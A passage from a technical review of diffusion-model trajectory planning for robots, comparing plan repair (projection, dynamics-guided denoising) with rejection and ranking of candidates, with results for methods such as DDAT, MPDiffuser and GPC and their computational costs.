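The choice of repair mattered a lot on the hopper. Both repair methods produced exactly feasible plans, but with one of them the hopper survived far less often than it did without repair. Each version had its own trained generator, so the repair step may not explain the whole gap.

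Some of the improvement in the last column may come from better selection. For each starting state, Bouvier and colleagues generated eight trajectories and chose the one predicted to satisfy the robot's constraints for longest, which for the walking robots means staying upright. They repaired the trajectories before choosing, so the predictions matched what the simulator would do. Without repair, the choice depends on predicted states that the robot may never reach.

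The timing of the repair also made a large difference. Early in denoising, a plan is still mostly noise, so projecting it then commits it to states that have little to do with the task. When DDAT projected from the start of denoising, the hopper survived 27% of the time, compared with 65% when projection began at low noise levels and 63% when it happened only at the end. A quadcopter that had to weave between obstacles never succeeded with early projection but succeeded about 80% of the time with either later schedule. Bouvier and colleagues also expected training with projections to help, but found that it didn't.

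On a real four-legged robot, the Unitree GO2, repaired plans succeeded in 23 of 30 trials and unrepaired plans in 10 of 30. The robot had to walk 3 m along a corridor 1 m wide without correcting its plan. The trials used only three trajectories from each model, each repeated ten times, so the results are better evidence about those six trajectories than about the methods in general. In simulation, both methods kept the GO2 upright in every trial, with similar rewards.

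### Correcting a plan while it takes shape

*Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* describes MPDiffuser, which needs no simulator. It uses two diffusion models trained on recordings. The planner generates states and actions together, while the dynamics model receives the actions and removes noise only from the states. At every denoising step, the dynamics model first adjusts the states to fit the current actions, and then the planner adjusts both. A ranker scores only the finished trajectories.

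The idea behind this is to stay close to the planner's distribution $p_{\text{pl}}$ while favouring trajectories that are likely under the dynamics. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures closeness, the best compromise is

$$q^*(\tau) \propto p_{\text{pl}}(\tau)\; p_{\text{dyn}}(\tau)^{\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{dyn}}$ multiplies the probabilities of the plan's transitions and $\lambda$ sets their weight. Alternating between the two models only approximates sampling from $q^*$, so the finished plans can still violate the dynamics.

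A test with a simulated pendulum shows why this matters for ranking. The controller had to swing the pendulum upright without exceeding a speed limit. The table gives success rates in percent for different numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Planner alone | MPDiffuser | SafeDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 69 | 49 |
| 4 | 89 | 84 | 62 |
| 8 | 91 | 93 | 47 |
| 16 | 88 | 93 | 42 |
| 32 | 74 | 92 | 46 |
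| 64 | 66 | 91 | 45 |

With the planner alone, success fell from 91% with eight candidates to 66% with 64. The worked example in the second section predicts this pattern when a minority of plans are infeasible and their scores vary widely. MPDiffuser kept nearly all of its gain. SafeDiffuser, an earlier method, did worst. It pushes the planned states below the speed limit but doesn't ensure that the actions lead to those states. Repairing a constraint violation without respecting the dynamics can therefore leave the real violation in place.

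The gains on the D4RL walking and running tasks were smaller. The planner alone averaged 82.7, MPDiffuser 84.9, and MPDiffuser with ranking among 64 candidates 85.1. On the Kitchen tasks, the three averages were 57.2, 67.0 and 70.4.

Several ablations support the alternating design:

- **More denoising:** MPDiffuser makes twice as many network calls as the planner alone. Doubling the planner's steps left its average on three datasets almost unchanged (69.3 and 68.8), while MPDiffuser scored 74.4 in nearly the same time as the doubled planner.
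- **Combined updates:** Adding the two models' corrections together in a single step lowered the average on three hopper datasets from 102.4 to 98.2.
- **Information about the task:** The dynamics model normally receives the desired return as an input. Without it, the average on the same three datasets as in the first test fell from 74.4 to 71.1.

The last result is a reason for caution, because real dynamics don't depend on the planner's target return. If the outcome of an action is partly random, a model given a high target return may learn to predict lucky outcomes.

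Repair did harm when the experimenters combined a planner trained on data that included expert behaviour with a dynamics model trained on less skilled behaviour. On the hopper, this combination scored 70.3, compared with 109.9 when both models learned from the better data and 98.2 when both learned from the worse. The dynamics model's training data contained none of the fast expert movements, and the model apparently changed good plans to resemble the movements it was trained on. A gate based on the same model might have rejected those plans, but it wouldn't have altered them.

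Ranking also lowered scores when the dynamics changed. After the experimenters limited the torque of one of the walker's ankles, MPDiffuser scored 58.6 without ranking and 51.0 with it. Retraining only the dynamics model on 100 new episodes raised the score without ranking to 66.4.

The closest comparison between repair and filtering is MPDiffuser against D-MPC, an earlier planner that applies its dynamics model only after generating action sequences. In a task where a robot arm carries a block to a target, MPDiffuser succeeded 75% of the time and D-MPC 60%. Adding 10,000 trajectories of random movements to the dynamics models' training data raised MPDiffuser to 86% and left D-MPC at 60%. A better filter can't help much if the generator seldom proposes a good plan, but MPDiffuser uses its dynamics model to improve the plans themselves. However, MPDiffuser also succeeded only 60% of the time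 when it generated a single plan, so it needed ranking to beat D-MPC.

### Candidates that need no repair

A planner can also avoid repair by generating only actions. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* with a method called Generative Predictive Control (GPC). A diffusion policy trained on demonstrations proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts the outcome of each, and a reward model picks the best. As with CEM candidates, the robot can attempt any proposal within its action limits, but the predicted outcome may be wrong.

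In a block-pushing task with known object positions, the world model's wrong predictions did little harm. The score measures the overlap between the block and its target, with 1 as a perfect match. It rose from 0.812 with a single proposal to 0.898 with 100, 0.932 with 1,000 and 0.934 with 5,000, without the decline seen with the pendulum. Replacing the world model with the true simulator gave 0.952. The world model's predictions were probably more reliable on the proposals it had to rank because those proposals resemble demonstrations and the model had also learned from random pushes.

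Planning from images leaves more room for error. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can generate a visually plausible future without preserving contact between objects or a firm grip. In GPC, a failed grasp could then receive a high reward, and repairing the actions would not reveal the mistake. Qi and colleagues found that performance on the image-based version of the pushing task was about 10% lower when they trained the world model on demonstrations alone than when they added random exploration.

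Ranking can't help if every proposal leads to a bad outcome. GPC can then adjust a proposal by gradient search through the world model. In the image-based task, one adjusted proposal scored 0.791, compared with 0.739 for the best of 100 unmodified proposals and 0.642 for the policy alone. But with known positions, the adjusted proposal scored 0.886, below the best of 1,000. Gradient search also loses some of the protection of staying close to the policy, as the CriticJEPA experiments showed.

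DDAT's simplest version also works by simulating planned actions, and its 13% survival rate on the hopper shows that proposed actions can be poor even when their results are predicted correctly. Bouvier and colleagues also tested a model that generated only actions. It earned a higher reward than their repaired plans on one four-legged robot (1,081 against 638) and a lower reward on another (911 against 1,080).

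### What repair costs

Repair usually takes more computation than a check. SAGE's learned check added little to planning time, whereas MPDiffuser took 0.58 seconds per action, compared with 0.29 for its planner alone. Reusing the previous plan and removing noise in only ten steps cut MPDiffuser's time to 0.06 seconds, with some loss of performance. At each step of the plan, DDAT's original projection simulates every combination of extreme actions, which takes 8 simulations for the hopper's three action dimensions, 64 for the walker's six and 4,096 for the GO2's twelve. The versions that start from a planned action need only one or two.

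Repair can be faster than a long search. On the shortest PushT tasks, GVP-WM took 86 seconds per episode and CEM took 277. These times apparently exclude video generation, because Ziakas and colleagues say direct execution, which needs the same video, takes negligible time. Computation time can rise quickly when a planner improves many image-based candidates. In GPC, ranking 100 proposals took 12 seconds per decision, while improving ten by gradient search took 374.

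Repair can also stop a plan from achieving its goal. Suppose candidate B was meant to get the point mass past a gate at 1 m before it closes in half a second. Repair moves the planned position from 1.5 m to 0.75 m, which is feasible but short of the gate. With the wall from the first section at 1.6 m, the repaired state is also a dead end. The planner therefore has to check the repaired plan against the other constraints, even if the original passed.

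A repaired plan also has to be scored again. If the repaired B kept its old score of 1.5, it would beat a feasible candidate that scores 1.0, even though it is now worth less. DDAT and MPDiffuser avoid this by ranking only after repair. The evaluator then scores plans that fit the dynamics better, but it can still overrate one because of an error in the world model or in its estimate of the outcome. Repair can also make the pool less varied, as when all three point-mass candidates became the same plan.

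Rejection leaves the surviving plans unchanged, so it suits a pool that still contains several good ones. It also exposes a bad batch by leaving the pool empty, so the planner can stop or try another generator. Repair nearly always returns a plan, even if the result hardly resembles the original. A planner could combine the two by measuring how far repair moves each candidate and rejecting those that move too far. For GVP-WM, such a limit might separate blurred videos from those worth ignoring, but Ziakas and colleagues didn't test one.
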